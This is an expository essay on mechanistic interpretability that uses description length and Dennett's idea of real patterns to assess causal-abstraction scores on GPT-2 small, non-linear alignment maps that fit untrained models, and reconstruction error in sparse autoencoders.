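After each layer, GPT-2 small's hidden states for the six tokens of a sum contain 4,608 activations. Pîslar and colleagues did not expect to find the sum of two numbers in any few of these, so they used distributed alignment search, which looks for directions in the hidden state instead of individual activations. The search starts with a hypothesis and adjusts the directions to bring the model's answers after interchange interventions closer to the hypothesis's predictions. Pîslar and colleagues trained each alignment for the sums on 256,000 examples and allowed it up to 256 directions. They got similar results with 64 and 128.

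Up to layer 4, the search could find each of the three numbers separately, which suggests that the model had not yet added anything. At layer 11, it could find only the complete sum. In between, the scores for the separate numbers and for the sums of two changed gradually. Of the sums of two, the sum of the first two numbers scored best. Pîslar and colleagues think this is probably because GPT-2 small processes text from left to right, so at the second number it can use the first but not the third.

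The hypothesis that the swapped part stands for the complete sum scored 100 per cent at every layer, including layers where the model had not yet added the numbers. This happens because the model gives the source's answer, as the hypothesis predicts, whenever the swapped part contains everything about the source that affects the answer. The hypothesis does not specify the order of the additions, and Pîslar and colleagues call it the trivial model.

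They conclude from the partial scores in the middle layers that GPT-2 small represents different quantities for different inputs. For example, it may already have added the first two numbers in some sums but not in others. The partial scores alone do not establish this. The model might instead add the first two numbers in every case but represent the result unreliably, or the search might have found only some of the relevant directions. These possibilities would lead to different kinds of error.

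### Three ways to score 90 per cent

Suppose an experimenter intervenes 1,000 times on a network that answers yes or no, and a hypothesis predicts 900 of the outcomes correctly. Listing the outcomes without the hypothesis takes 1,000 bits. As with the bar codes, the number of bits needed to correct the hypothesis depends on where its 100 errors fall.

If the errors are scattered at random, encoding them takes about 469 bits, calculated from the binary entropy. The hypothesis then saves about 531 bits, minus the few needed to state it, and the errors contain no further regularity.

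The hypothesis might instead be exactly right in 800 cases and no better than chance in the other 200, for instance all those whose base contains *or*. It will get about 100 of the 200 right by luck, so it still scores 90 per cent. The shortest description applies the hypothesis to the 800 cases and lists the outcomes of the rest. This takes 200 bits plus the description of the class. If "cases with *or* in the base" takes 30 bits, the total is 230.

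All 100 errors might also form one class that is easy to describe. For example, the hypothesis might be wrong exactly when both inputs begin with "not". We can then correct it by adding "give the opposite answer if both inputs begin with *not*", which takes perhaps 30 bits and leaves no errors.

| Where the 100 errors fall | Bits for the errors | With a 30-bit class description |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered at random | 469 | 469 |
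| Among 200 identifiable cases, at chance | 200 + class description | 230 |
| In one describable class | Class description only | 30 |

A score of 90 per cent can therefore mean a good description with some noise, one that is exact within a limited range, or an approximate one when a better description exists. In all three cases, the original hypothesis is a real pattern by Dennett's definition. A researcher who accepts it and stops there misses an exact description if the errors form one class, but loses nothing if they are scattered. Telling these cases apart requires examining the failures, which a reader who sees only the score cannot do.

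Calling the failures an exception shortens the description only if the class has a short description itself. If someone picks out 200 of the 1,000 cases after seeing the results and no rule connects them, it takes about 717 bits to specify which cases they are, far more than the 269 bits the class could save.

### Combining partial descriptions

Earlier researchers looked for cases where a description holds without error. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) took 1,000 examples of a task in which a network judges the logical relation between two sentences. It linked two examples if interventions between them succeeded in both directions, then looked for the largest group in which every example was linked to every other. Pîslar and colleagues consider this too rigid, because a single failed intervention breaks up a group.

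They propose to divide the inputs among several high-level models. In an example they made up, the combined model is that GPT-2 small starts by adding the first two numbers if the first number is at most 3, starts with the last two if it is between 4 and 6, and adds all three at once if it is larger. In the experiments, a program forms the groups. For each high-level model, it ranks the inputs by how many interventions succeed with them and adds inputs to a group as long as the group's accuracy stays above a chosen level. It keeps the largest group, then repeats the process with the remaining inputs. Inputs that fit none of these models go to the trivial model.

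Pîslar and colleagues measure the strength of a combined model by the share of inputs that it does not assign to the trivial model. The trivial model is always right but doesn't explain the intermediate steps, so using it for fewer inputs makes the combined model stronger but tends to lower its accuracy. At layer 7, combined models for the sums covered more inputs than single models when the required accuracy was 90 per cent or more, but not when it was 80 per cent.

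In their other task, GPT-2 small had to work out whether a logical formula is true. Each formula combines two truth values, X and Y, with "and" or "or", and may also negate X, Y or the whole expression, which makes 64 possible inputs. GPT-2 small again learned to answer all of them correctly. It might negate X and Y as instructed, combine them and then apply the outer negation, or it might use De Morgan's laws, by which "not (not-X and Y)" becomes "X or not-Y". At layer 10, no single model of the computation covered more than half of the inputs without error. One combination of models covered 75 per cent. In that combination, the layer represents X as given for some inputs, and the value after any negation of X for others. Another combination, which included a step from the De Morgan method, covered 88 per cent. When Pîslar and colleagues required only 80 per cent accuracy, every model, single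 or combined, covered all 64 inputs.

These results are some evidence that the failures are not scattered. Within a group of 32 inputs, there are 992 interventions with different inputs as base and source. If one intervention in ten failed at random, the chance of finding any 32 inputs for which all 992 succeed would be less than one in 10²⁷. Pîslar and colleagues do not give a rule that describes their groups, but for so few inputs even a plain list is short. Specifying which 32 of the 64 inputs belong to a group takes about 61 bits, and there are 4,032 interventions between different inputs. However, we could not use a list to predict how GPT-2 small would treat a new case, such as a sum with the number 11, as we could with a rule about the size of the first number.

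The increase in coverage is smaller when measured in interventions rather than inputs, because the program tests each group only with interventions inside it. Suppose that the 48 inputs in the 75 per cent result form one group of 32 and one of 16. Only 1,232 of the 4,032 interventions then have both inputs in the same group. Adding the second group raises the share of inputs covered from 50 to 75 per cent, but the share of interventions covered only from 25 to 31 per cent. The tests inside a group can also fail to distinguish between hypotheses. The hypothesis that the layer represents X before negation and the hypothesis that it represents X after negation predict the same outcome whenever the base and the source both negate X, or neither does. A perfect score in a group of such inputs would support both hypotheses equally.

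Description length lets us compare coverage with accuracy. For yes-or-no outcomes, a description that covers every intervention with 90 per cent accuracy saves as many bits as one that covers 53 per cent without error, if the errors are scattered. The equivalent coverage is 71 per cent at 95 per cent accuracy and 28 per cent at 80 per cent accuracy. The two groups of 32 and 16 inputs cover 31 per cent of interventions without error, but listing the groups uses up most of the difference, so they save about as many bits as a single model that covers everything with 80 per cent accuracy. Someone who only wants the shortest description has little reason to prefer either, but someone who has to rely on individual predictions will want the exact one, even though it makes no prediction in many cases.

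### When the experimenter chooses the inputs

McAllister argued that an experimenter can change which pattern gives the shortest description by rearranging the other causes at work. This seems to apply directly to intervention scores, because the probability distribution over interventions is one of the three choices in Geiger and colleagues' definition. The hypothesis that is exact in 800 cases and at chance in 200 can get different scores on the same network. An experimenter who draws a fifth of the test cases from the 200 will report 90 per cent, one who avoids the 200 will report 100 per cent, and one who uses only the 200 will report about 50 per cent.

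This is a good objection to quoting a score without saying which inputs it comes from. It has less force for GPT-2 small's sums, because there are only 1,000 of them and a program can test every pairing. An experimenter who does this can't improve the score by leaving out awkward cases. The objection has more force for ordinary language, where no test can cover every sentence.

The experimenter's freedom to choose inputs can also help identify the kind of error. If a score changes sharply when someone selects inputs by a simple rule, such as leaving out all formulas with "or", the errors must be concentrated in an identifiable class. If the errors are scattered, no simple rule will change the score by much, because a rule that did would also shorten the list of errors. This test requires the experimenter to choose the rule without regard to the individual results, or else to count the bits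 needed to state it, because any score can be raised to 100 per cent by deleting the failures one at a time.

McAllister would deny that this affects whether a pattern is real. He holds that no property of the noise, including its size and whether it contains patterns of its own, can count against a pattern, because the noise is only what happens to accompany the pattern in one data set. He is right that structured errors don't make a pattern bogus. Jones's pattern, for example, remains real after Brown finds a regularity in its errors. But structured errors show that a better description of the same data exists, and a researcher who wants to know how a network works has good reason to look for it.

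### Approximation in physics

Physicists rely on many descriptions that are only approximately true, without concluding that the things described are unreal. *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond* (Wallace, 2024) uses Dennett's idea of real patterns to explain why. Wallace wrote the paper for the MIT Press volume, which also covers the evaluation of causal models, according to Penguin Random House.

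Wallace's main example is a sealed box of fluid a few centimetres wide. At one level, the box contains about 10²⁴ atoms, and a full description takes 6 × 10²⁴ numbers for their positions and velocities. At another level, it contains a continuous fluid, which physicists describe with a few smooth functions for density, pressure and temperature, and the Navier–Stokes equation for how these change. Fluids do not appear in the theory of atoms, but Wallace argues that the fluid is a pattern in the atoms' behavior, and that the pattern is real because the theory that refers to it is useful, in particular for its "explanatory power and predictive reliability". He calls this principle Dennett's criterion. Unlike the definition in terms of bits, it does not involve description length, and it includes explanation as well as prediction.

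The approximation is in the relation between the two theories. According to Wallace, the atoms approximately instantiate the theory of fluids, meaning that some of the quantities that describe the atoms behave very nearly as if they had laws of their own. A physicist can therefore calculate how those quantities will change without tracking the individual atoms. Wallace regards this as a purely mathematical fact. Usefulness matters when we choose how to describe it, for instance whether to call density or mass the more basic property of a fluid.

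Interchange interventions test for something similar. If GPT-2 small has added the first two numbers by layer 7, its answer should from then on depend on those two numbers only through their sum. An experimenter who swaps in the sum from another input should be able to predict the answer without knowing anything else about that input. If the prediction fails, either the answer depends on something else as well, or the swapped part does not represent the sum properly.

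The high-level variables in the language model also relate to its parts much as fluid variables relate to atoms. In the clearest derivations of fluid dynamics that Wallace knows, the fluid corresponds to the slowest variations, across the whole box, in how the atoms are distributed. Every atom contributes a little to each of these variations. Wallace says that physicists do not derive fluid dynamics by treating a region of fluid as simply the atoms in that region. Likewise, distributed alignment search looks for directions to which many activations contribute, instead of a separate set of activations for each number. If a realist expects every high-level variable to have its own set of parts, fluids do not meet that expectation either.

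Wallace ties each high-level description to certain scales and circumstances, but he sets no limit on how much error an approximation may contain. Predictions based on a person's beliefs, for example, can become less reliable or fail after brain damage or under LSD. He does not think such restrictions make beliefs less real, because the theories of atoms and electrons have them too. The failures he mentions are describable, since people who use a high-level theory can often say in advance when it will break down. They can then treat those cases separately without giving up the theory.

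Combined models are an attempt to find the circumstances in which a description of a network holds. Physicists can derive the equations of fluid dynamics from the behavior of atoms, so they know when to expect the approximation to hold. For some fluids, above all dilute gases, they have also calculated quantities such as viscosity that match measurements. Pîslar and colleagues have no such derivation from GPT-2 small's weights. They found the groups by trying out interventions, so they can say for which inputs a description succeeded but not why it fails for the others.

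## An untrained network matched to an algorithm: patterns supplied by the interpreter

Pîslar and colleagues looked for sums in directions of GPT-2 small's hidden state, so their alignment maps could only rotate the state before part of it was swapped. The theory of causal abstraction also allows much more flexible maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried such maps in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* and found that language models with random weights matched an algorithm perfectly, although those models could not do the task the algorithm solves.

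### Perfect scores without training

The task is to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The right answer is Juana, the person who is not giving. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. If an experimenter replaces its value with the value from a sentence in which the first person gives, the answer should change to Kristi.

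Sutter and colleagues tested this algorithm on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. An alignment map first rewrites a model's hidden state in new coordinates. The experimenter swaps some of these coordinates between two sentences, and the map then runs backwards to turn the result into a hidden state again. A linear map only rotates or reflects the state. The non-linear maps were small neural networks built so that every step can be reversed, and they become more flexible with more layers. The results for the largest model depended heavily on the map:

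| Alignment map | Score with random weights | Score after full training |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Low, like the model's own accuracy | Close to 100% |
| Non-linear, 1 or 2 layers | Below 100% | 100% |
| Non-linear, 8 layers | About 100% | About 100% |

This model began to do the task only around training step 3,000, but the eight-layer map had matched it to the algorithm from the start. The two smallest models never learned the task. Their scores were perfect with random weights and fell after training, so the score did not measure whether a model could do the task.

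Sutter and colleagues also used a network with three layers of 16 neurons, trained to decide whether two pairs of items are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. They included a third type of map, the identity map, which leaves the activations unchanged, so the experimenter swaps individual neurons. It generally scored worst. Linear maps did well in the early layers, but their scores fell substantially in the third. Non-linear maps scored almost perfectly in every layer. Whether the third layer seems to keep the two comparisons separate therefore depends on the type of map used. When the network's weights were random, the most flexible map still scored over 80 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

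The researchers measured all these scores on interventions they had not used to fit the maps, so the maps generalized beyond the individual cases they were fitted to.

### Why a suitable map always exists

Sutter and colleagues prove that some map will match any algorithm to any network under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as sentences can.
2. Different inputs produce different hidden states at every layer.
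3. At every layer, each possible answer has some hidden state that leads to it.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one neuron per layer to spare.
5. The network solves the task.

They also prove that the second assumption almost certainly holds for transformers with random weights, if we ignore computer rounding. The fifth assumption excludes networks that cannot do the task, so the theorem does not cover the untrained models, and the evidence about them is purely experimental.

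To illustrate the proof with the sums that GPT-2 small learned, suppose someone wants to show that a layer represents the sum of the first two numbers.

1. The 1,000 possible sums produce 1,000 different hidden states. We choose new coordinates so that every single coordinate has a different value for each of them. The first coordinate alone then identifies the whole input, and we can look up the sum of its first two numbers.
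2. We swap the first coordinate of 4 + 2 + 8 for that of 3 + 9 + 7. No input produces this mixture of coordinates, so we are free to decide which hidden state the map should turn it into.
3. The mixture identifies both inputs, so we can work out the algorithm's answer, which is 12 + 8 = 20. We pick an unused hidden state from which the later layers answer 20, and assign it to the mixture.
4. We do the same for every other mixture. Hidden states that nobody has disturbed stay as they are, so the network's ordinary answers remain correct. If the algorithm has further variables in later layers, we repeat the procedure there.

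The same steps work for the hypothesis that the layer represents the sum of the first and third numbers. We only need to assign the mixture to a hidden state that leads to 10 + 2 = 12. Both hypotheses then score 100 per cent on the same layer. The map is in effect a table with nearly a million entries, and whoever fills it in has to do all the additions first.

The theorem does not guarantee that training can find such a map. Sutter and colleagues tried an algorithm for the pairs task that copies the first item and does all the comparing later. Scores stayed around 50 per cent with every type of map. A non-linear map fitted to 1,000 interventions got over 99 per cent of them right, but with 1.28 million it never exceeded 55 per cent, even on the interventions used to fit it. Each outcome is one bit, so the map could evidently store a thousand bits but not a million.

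Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow any map can match a network to any algorithm, but allowing only linear maps means assuming that networks store information in directions, and there is growing evidence that they don't always do so. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to trade a map's complexity against its accuracy, and recommend deciding case by case.

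### A perfect score for a bogus pattern

This is a hard case for Dennett's definition. Suppose an experimenter runs 10,000 new interventions on an untrained Pythia model, each with two possible answers. Listing the outcomes takes 10,000 bits. The algorithm might take 100 bits to state, and it predicts every outcome correctly, so there is no noise. By this measure, the algorithm is a cleaner pattern than the rotation in GPT-J or the tracking of subjects in pythia-1b. Yet the model's weights are random, and nobody would say it tracks who is giving the mango.

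The algorithm is a real pattern in the answers that the language model and the map produce together, just as McAllister's pattern Q was real in the combined effects of two sets of causes. The outcomes do not show how much of the pattern is due to the model.

An easy check for an untrained model is to run it without swapping anything. The map and its reversal then cancel out, and the model gives its usual poor answers. The algorithm therefore fails on the undisturbed model, which is what it was supposed to describe. This check does not help with a network that has learned its task. GPT-2 small gets every sum right under both of the maps constructed above, so its ordinary answers are no reason to prefer one map over the other.

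### Adding the map to the description

In his 2021 paper *Really Real Patterns*, Tyler Millhouse argues that a pattern is less real the more complicated an interpretation it needs. He measures how complicated an interpretation is by the length of the program that translates states of the system into states of the pattern. The Santa Fe Institute reports his example of researchers who scanned a dead salmon's brain and found a signal that correlated with social perspective-taking. Turning scanner measurements into a map of brain activity takes a lot of interpretation, which can introduce patterns that the brain does not contain.

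Millhouse's criterion ranks the cases so far sensibly. A program that finds gliders on a Game of Life grid needs only the few shapes a glider takes. A program that finds a variable along one direction in a hidden state needs the numbers that specify that direction. The table constructed in the proof needs nearly a million entries, and the match with an untrained Pythia model needs a whole additional network.

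We can combine this with Dennett's definition by counting the map as part of the description. We count it because it was selected to make the algorithm fit, even though someone who wants to predict the outcomes needs only the algorithm and the two sentences. There are 2ᵏ maps of k bits, so one of them will probably fit about k yes-or-no outcomes by luck. The sender who invents a short name for a frame after seeing it has the same unfair advantage. A map's success therefore counts as evidence only if the map saves more bits than its own length.

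GPT-2 small's hidden state has 768 numbers for each token. A direction in it, at 8 bits per number, takes 6,144 bits. If a hypothesis gets 90 per cent of yes-or-no outcomes right, it saves 0.531 bits per intervention, so it repays the cost of the direction after about 11,600 interventions. The table compares this with other maps:

| What the map specifies | Bits for the map | Accuracy | Interventions needed to repay it |
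|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron out of 768 | 10 | 90% | 19 |
| One direction in 768 dimensions | 6,144 | 90% | About 11,600 |
| One direction in 768 dimensions | 6,144 | 100% | 6,144 |
| A million parameters, 8 bits each | 8,000,000 | 100% | 8,000,000 |

Sutter and colleagues fitted each map for their small network to 1.28 million interventions. Over that many interventions, a direction in GPT-2 small would save more than a hundred times as many bits as it takes to specify, but a map with a million parameters would still save far fewer bits than it takes to specify, even if it predicted every result correctly.

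However, experimenters can generate as many interventions as they have computing time for. If the large map keeps predicting correctly, its predictions will eventually save more bits than the 8 million needed to describe it. We could then rule out luck, but the match might still come mostly from the map rather than the network. To find out what the network contributes, we can compare it with an untrained network of the same design. After training, Pythia-410M matches the algorithm under a rotation, whereas with random weights it needs a flexible non-linear map. Training therefore lets the interpreter use a simpler map, a difference we would miss if we tested only eight-layer maps.

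This comparison is also limited, because even a rotation may contribute part of the solution. Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy.

### What a fitted map really costs

Counting parameters tends to overstate how many bits it takes to describe a map. Few maps need 8 bits for every parameter. If we keep only the sign of each of the 768 numbers, a typical direction turns by about 37 degrees and takes 768 bits to describe instead of 6,144. Some variables might still be recognizable at that angle. Many different settings of a neural network's parameters also produce exactly the same map, so a list of parameters includes distinctions that don't affect the map.

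A better measure is how many interventions it takes to learn the map. As with the labelled photographs, we can count the bits in a short training program and the corrections instead of the finished parameters. Here, the sender and receiver also both have the language model, and they refit the map before each intervention.

Suppose the training program takes 2,000 bits and the experimenter runs 10,000 interventions. The predictions are no better than chance for the first 500, right 80 per cent of the time for the next 1,500, and right 90 per cent of the time after that. The first stage saves nothing, the second saves 417 bits and the third saves 4,248. Subtracting the 2,000 bits for the training program leaves 2,665, so the pattern passes. If we had subtracted 6,144 bits for the direction instead, the pattern would have failed by 834 bits, even with 90 per cent accuracy from the start.

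A simpler method is to fit the map on one set of interventions and count bits only on another. The map cannot have been selected to suit outcomes in the second set, so its length no longer matters. This method is less thorough because it ignores how much data the fitting required.

Both methods are fairer to large maps than counting parameters is, but this also makes them less effective against the untrained models. If a map with a million parameters can be fitted using 50,000 interventions, it can pass long before the eight-millionth intervention. Sutter and colleagues' perfect scores were already measured on sentences that the maps had not been fitted to.

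The problem appeared when Sutter and colleagues fitted a map on sentences with one set of names and got a low score on sentences with entirely different names. The original success was projectible to new sentences about the same people but not to new people. An algorithm that depends only on who is named first should work for any names, so this failure counts heavily against the match.

No finite test can guarantee such projectibility. A comment under *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, an online forum discussion, gives a simple proof. If a network matches an algorithm on inputs 1 to n, another network can agree with it on all of those inputs but behave differently on input n + 1, so that the algorithm no longer fits. To conclude anything about untested inputs, a researcher has to assume that the network treats them the same way as the tested ones.

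Researchers had a similar debate about probes, which are programs trained to read a property out of a network's activations. A powerful probe might learn the property by itself instead of finding it in the network. Sutter and colleagues list several proposed remedies, including probes judged by description length, but say the debate was never settled.

### Every algorithm implemented, few of them explanatory

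Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem and compare it to arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle. Putnam and Searle pointed out that if implementing a computation only takes some mapping from physical states to computational ones, almost anything implements almost any computation. Many philosophers thought they could avoid this result by requiring the system's causal structure to match the computation's. The theorem shows that this requirement is not enough, because the theorem's maps also match the effects of interventions.

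Geiger and colleagues are nevertheless inclined to say that a network implements an algorithm whenever some map, however complicated, makes the two agree. They reason that such a map gives perfect control over the network. Someone who has it can make GPT-2 small answer as if only the sum of the first two numbers had changed. But they deny that every implementation provides a good explanation. Besides understanding the behavior we have already observed, we usually want to know how a system will handle new cases and how it will respond to further training.

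Their example is a child who can say whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces are alike in the sense of the pairs task. If the child does this by judging each pair and then comparing the two judgements, we would expect the child to succeed with a pair of arrows too, provided the child can tell up from down. If the child fails, the algorithm described at most what the child did with shapes and faces. For language models, they cite experiments in which researchers used linear maps to locate an algorithm's variables and then predict how the models would handle unusual versions of a task, such as prices in Turkish lira.

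This reply fits Dennett's view well because it makes a pattern's value depend on what the pattern predicts. It also explains why the test with new names was so informative. But it leaves the word "implements" with very little meaning. If GPT-2 small implements every algorithm for adding three numbers, someone who says it implements one of them has not yet explained anything about how it adds. They also have to specify the map and show that it works in new cases.

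We can't rely on bad matches being hard to find, because in the experiments with names, training found maps that matched untrained models to the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues offer some reassurance by noting that Sutter and colleagues had great difficulty finding the maps that the theorem promises, and that even non-linear maps with many layers failed, but the evidence for this comes from the algorithm that copies the first item.

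They also describe a simple circuit that raises a problem for Millhouse's criterion. One part of the circuit computes whether the first pair matches, and another computes the final answer to the pairs task directly from all four items. No part compares the second pair separately, but we can always infer the result of that comparison from the other two results. For example, if the first pair does not match and the final answer is no, then the second pair must match. This interpretation takes a single logical step, so Millhouse's criterion makes the second comparison almost as real as the first.

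Many people would deny that the circuit makes the second comparison. Geiger and colleagues think this intuition is about what makes a good explanation. The difference also appears when we intervene, because to imitate a change in the first comparison alone, an experimenter has to replace two of the circuit's functions instead of setting one value. Perhaps a measure of an interpretation's complexity should therefore include the instructions for intervening on the circuit as well as those for reading its state.

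### Simple in which language?

All of these measures depend on the language used to write the map. If the language names each of GPT-2 small's neurons, specifying one neuron takes 10 bits and specifying an arbitrary direction takes 6,144. If it instead names 768 rotated directions, specifying one of those directions takes 10 bits and specifying a neuron takes thousands. Similarly, the networks that multiply looked simple only with the numbers arranged by exponent.

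Chaitin's point about the translation manual limits this dependence. Its exact form is the invariance theorem of algorithmic information theory. For any two general-purpose programming languages U and V, there is a constant c such that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every string x.

K_U(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x in language U, and c is the length of the longer of two translation programs, one for each direction.

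The theorem does not limit the size of c. Someone could take an ordinary language and add a one-letter name for a particular map with a million parameters. The translation program must then specify the whole map, so c is about 8 million bits. The theorem still holds, but in the new language this map is far simpler than any ordinary direction.

A growing list of outcomes will eventually outweigh even such a large constant. But Millhouse's criterion concerns one particular map, which does not get longer as the experimenter runs more interventions, so we can't use the theorem to determine which of two given maps is simpler.

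One remedy is to choose the language before examining the network, so that researchers cannot add a name for a map after finding that it works. Another is to base the language on how the network computes. Geiger and colleagues think an algorithm predicts new cases better if its variables are encoded in a way that is "native to how the system works". A layer starts by computing weighted sums of activations, so it can read a direction in a single step. The network would need several more layers to read a coordinate defined by an eight-layer map. This reason for preferring linear maps does not depend on what researchers find convenient.

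But it does not justify using only linear maps. Several later layers together can use information that no single layer could extract. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and had learned to repeat a list of symbols. These networks stored each symbol as a direction and its place in the list as a distance along that direction. If the same symbol occurred twice, both occurrences lay on one line, so a linear map could not separate them. Geiger and colleagues knew of no algorithmic variable stored non-linearly in a large pretrained language model, but they expect the right restrictions on maps to vary with the kind of system and the task.

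The comparison with an untrained network depends less on the choice of language. A language that shortens the descriptions of eight-layer maps in general shortens them for both networks, but in any language, only the trained network matches the algorithm under a rotation.

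## Feature dictionaries for language models: deciding what counts as noise

A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that learns a long list of directions, called a dictionary, and describes each hidden state of the original network as a sum of a few of them. Each direction is a candidate feature. Unlike with an alignment map, researchers don't need to start with an algorithm they hope to find in the network. The sum rarely matches the hidden state exactly, so they have to decide whether the difference is noise.

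### From a hidden state to a few features

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, write out the procedure. An encoder reads the hidden state x and computes a strength for every feature, setting nearly all of them to zero. A decoder multiplies each remaining strength by its feature's direction and adds up the results:

x = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + e

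Here b is a fixed offset, the d's are directions, the z's are strengths, and e is the reconstruction error. Training makes e small, while a penalty or a fixed limit keeps the number of active features low.

Suppose a state has only three numbers, (2.1, 2.9, 0.2), and the dictionary contains a feature with the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). At a strength of 3.6, this feature gives (2.16, 2.88, 0) and leaves an error of (−0.06, 0.02, 0.2). Someone who wants the exact state needs the feature's name, its strength and three small corrections.

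The equation holds for any dictionary, however bad, just as McAllister's sum of a pattern and a remainder holds for any pattern. So we have to count bits to find out whether the features are a real pattern.

### What the features cost and what they save

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat a sparse autoencoder as a way of sending hidden states to a friend. The sender transmits the decoder once, then the active features for each token. If L of the D features are active and each strength takes B bits, a token takes at most about

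L × (B + log₂ D) bits.

The logarithm is the number of bits needed to identify each active feature. For one layer of GPT-2 small, with 65 active features out of 25,000 and 7 bits for each feature's strength, the total is 1,405 bits. Sending all 768 numbers at 7 bits each takes 5,376 bits.

Ayonrinde and colleagues also consider the sparsest dictionary, in which every possible text of 128 tokens has its own entry and only one entry is active at a time. They calculate that it needs 13,993 bits per token, but they seem to have multiplied the two terms in the brackets. Adding them, as the formula requires, gives about 2,006 bits, which is still more than 1,405.

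A dictionary with entries only for the states that occurred saves nothing, because the sender also has to transmit the dictionary. For a million tokens, naming an entry takes only 20 bits, but the million entries take 5,376 bits each, so the total is slightly more than sending the states directly would take. Dennett excluded one-letter names for his six frames for the same reason. The dictionary of 25,000 features adds only about 134 bits per token over a million tokens.

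As Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison between 1,405 and 5,376 bits is also unfair because the features account for 93 per cent of the variance, whereas the full list of numbers loses nothing. A complete count includes the error. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) includes it, interpreting its training objective as three code lengths, for the error, the strengths and the dictionary.

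If the 768 numbers vary equally and follow bell curves, knowing the features saves roughly ½ log₂(1/0.07), or 1.92, bits on each number. That is 1,473 bits in total, but sending the features takes 1,405, so the net saving is 68 bits out of 5,376, before counting the dictionary. A better code for the features would save more, and the true figure also depends on how unevenly the numbers vary. But someone who insists on the exact state evidently gains much less from this dictionary than the first comparison suggests.

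### How much error to accept

We can use the same count to decide when to stop adding features. Describing one more active feature takes 21.6 bits, so it is worth including only if it shortens the corrections by more than that. Under the assumptions above, it has to remove about 4 per cent of the remaining error to do this. When no feature in the dictionary does, the remaining error is noise relative to that dictionary.

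Ayonrinde and colleagues use a different rule because they do not want to send the corrections. They set a tolerance ε, which limits either the reconstruction error or the damage to the language model's predictions, and then choose the autoencoder with the shortest description among those that stay within it. As with the sea heights, the user's purpose determines only how much error is acceptable.

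They tested this on images of handwritten digits, comparing autoencoders with the same reconstruction error. Narrow dictionaries needed many active features per image, mostly dots and small fragments, and recording the strengths of those features took most of the bits. Very wide dictionaries needed few active features, but the features looked like whole digits from the data set, and identifying which ones were active took many bits. A dictionary of intermediate width gave the shortest description, and its features were pen strokes that could appear in several digits.

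Sparsity alone would have favoured the widest dictionary. Suppose two properties, A and B, each occur in 10 per cent of tokens, independently of each other. A dictionary can have one feature for each, or three features for "A only", "B only" and "both". The three features are sparser, with an average of 0.19 active per token instead of 0.20. But if we encode each feature separately, the three features take 0.954 bits per token, while the two take 0.938. If A and B instead occur together in 9 per cent of tokens and each alone in 1 per cent, the three features take 0.598 bits and the two still take 0.938, so a separate feature for "both" is now worthwhile.

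This difference exists only because we encode the features separately. A code that used their correlations would need the same number of bits for both dictionaries. Ayonrinde and colleagues require separate encoding so that people can understand each feature without considering all the others, a property they call independent additivity. Their criterion therefore combines compression with a condition about human understanding.

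Overly specific features also occur in large language models. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) wrote twelve prompts that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". No feature was active for all twelve, and features tended to be less general in larger dictionaries.

### Blocks instead of single directions

A dictionary's length also depends on what kind of entry it allows. The helix in GPT-J includes circles, and a position on a circle takes two coordinates. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) therefore group directions into blocks. Their autoencoders select a few blocks and may use every direction inside them.

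This can save bits on names. If a concept has three coordinates, describing it with three separate features at 21.6 bits each takes about 65 bits. Naming one of 8,333 blocks and giving three coordinates at 8 bits each takes about 37 bits.

Fel and colleagues compared block dictionaries with dictionaries of single directions on DINOv3, a vision model. All three of their block designs gave shorter descriptions, and the concepts they found typically had two to four dimensions. This evidence is newer than the GPT-2 calculation, but it does not establish that blocks also give shorter descriptions of language models.

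In a separate test, Fel and colleagues constructed data from known shapes such as circles and spheres. The blocks recovered 93 to 97 per cent of the variance in each shape's contribution. An ordinary autoencoder split each shape among many features, and the best match for each shape recovered only about 53 per cent. Nobody can make this comparison for a trained network, because its true shapes are unknown. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) accordingly treats recovering a network's structure as a separate goal from reconstruction and sparsity, which training rewards.

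### How much of the error is predictable

Engels and colleagues examined autoencoders for the 2-billion-weight and 9-billion-weight versions of Google's Gemma 2 and the 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1. They fitted a linear formula that predicts the error e from the hidden state x on 150,000 states and tested it on 97,000 others. The formula accounted for 15 to 72 per cent of the variance in the errors, depending on the autoencoder. Another formula predicted only the size of the error and accounted for 70 to 95 per cent.

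We cannot convert these percentages directly into bits saved. The error is x minus the reconstruction, so anyone who has x and the autoencoder can compute it exactly, but the receiver has only the active features. If an autoencoder left out half of the numbers in every state, a linear formula could predict its error perfectly from x, but the receiver would still know nothing about the missing half.

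The percentages suggest that the autoencoders keep failing in the same directions. Engels and colleagues checked that the formula was doing more than correcting reconstructions that were too small. They suggest adding a separate channel for the directions the autoencoders miss, in which many can be active at once.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) gives a simplified model of how such neglect can arise, in which a hidden state consists of one strong, stable cue and variation spread thinly over many other directions. Suppose there are 100 of these directions and together they contribute as much to the state's squared length as the cue does. A code that keeps only the largest coordinate then retains the cue and loses half of the squared length. Adding any one of the other directions would remove only about 1 per cent of the remaining error, too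 little to justify the 21.6 bits needed to send it. Sending all 100 as one block takes 800 bits, which is worthwhile if the block removes about three quarters of the remaining error. So variation that counts as noise when the dictionary has only single features can count as pattern when it includes a large block.

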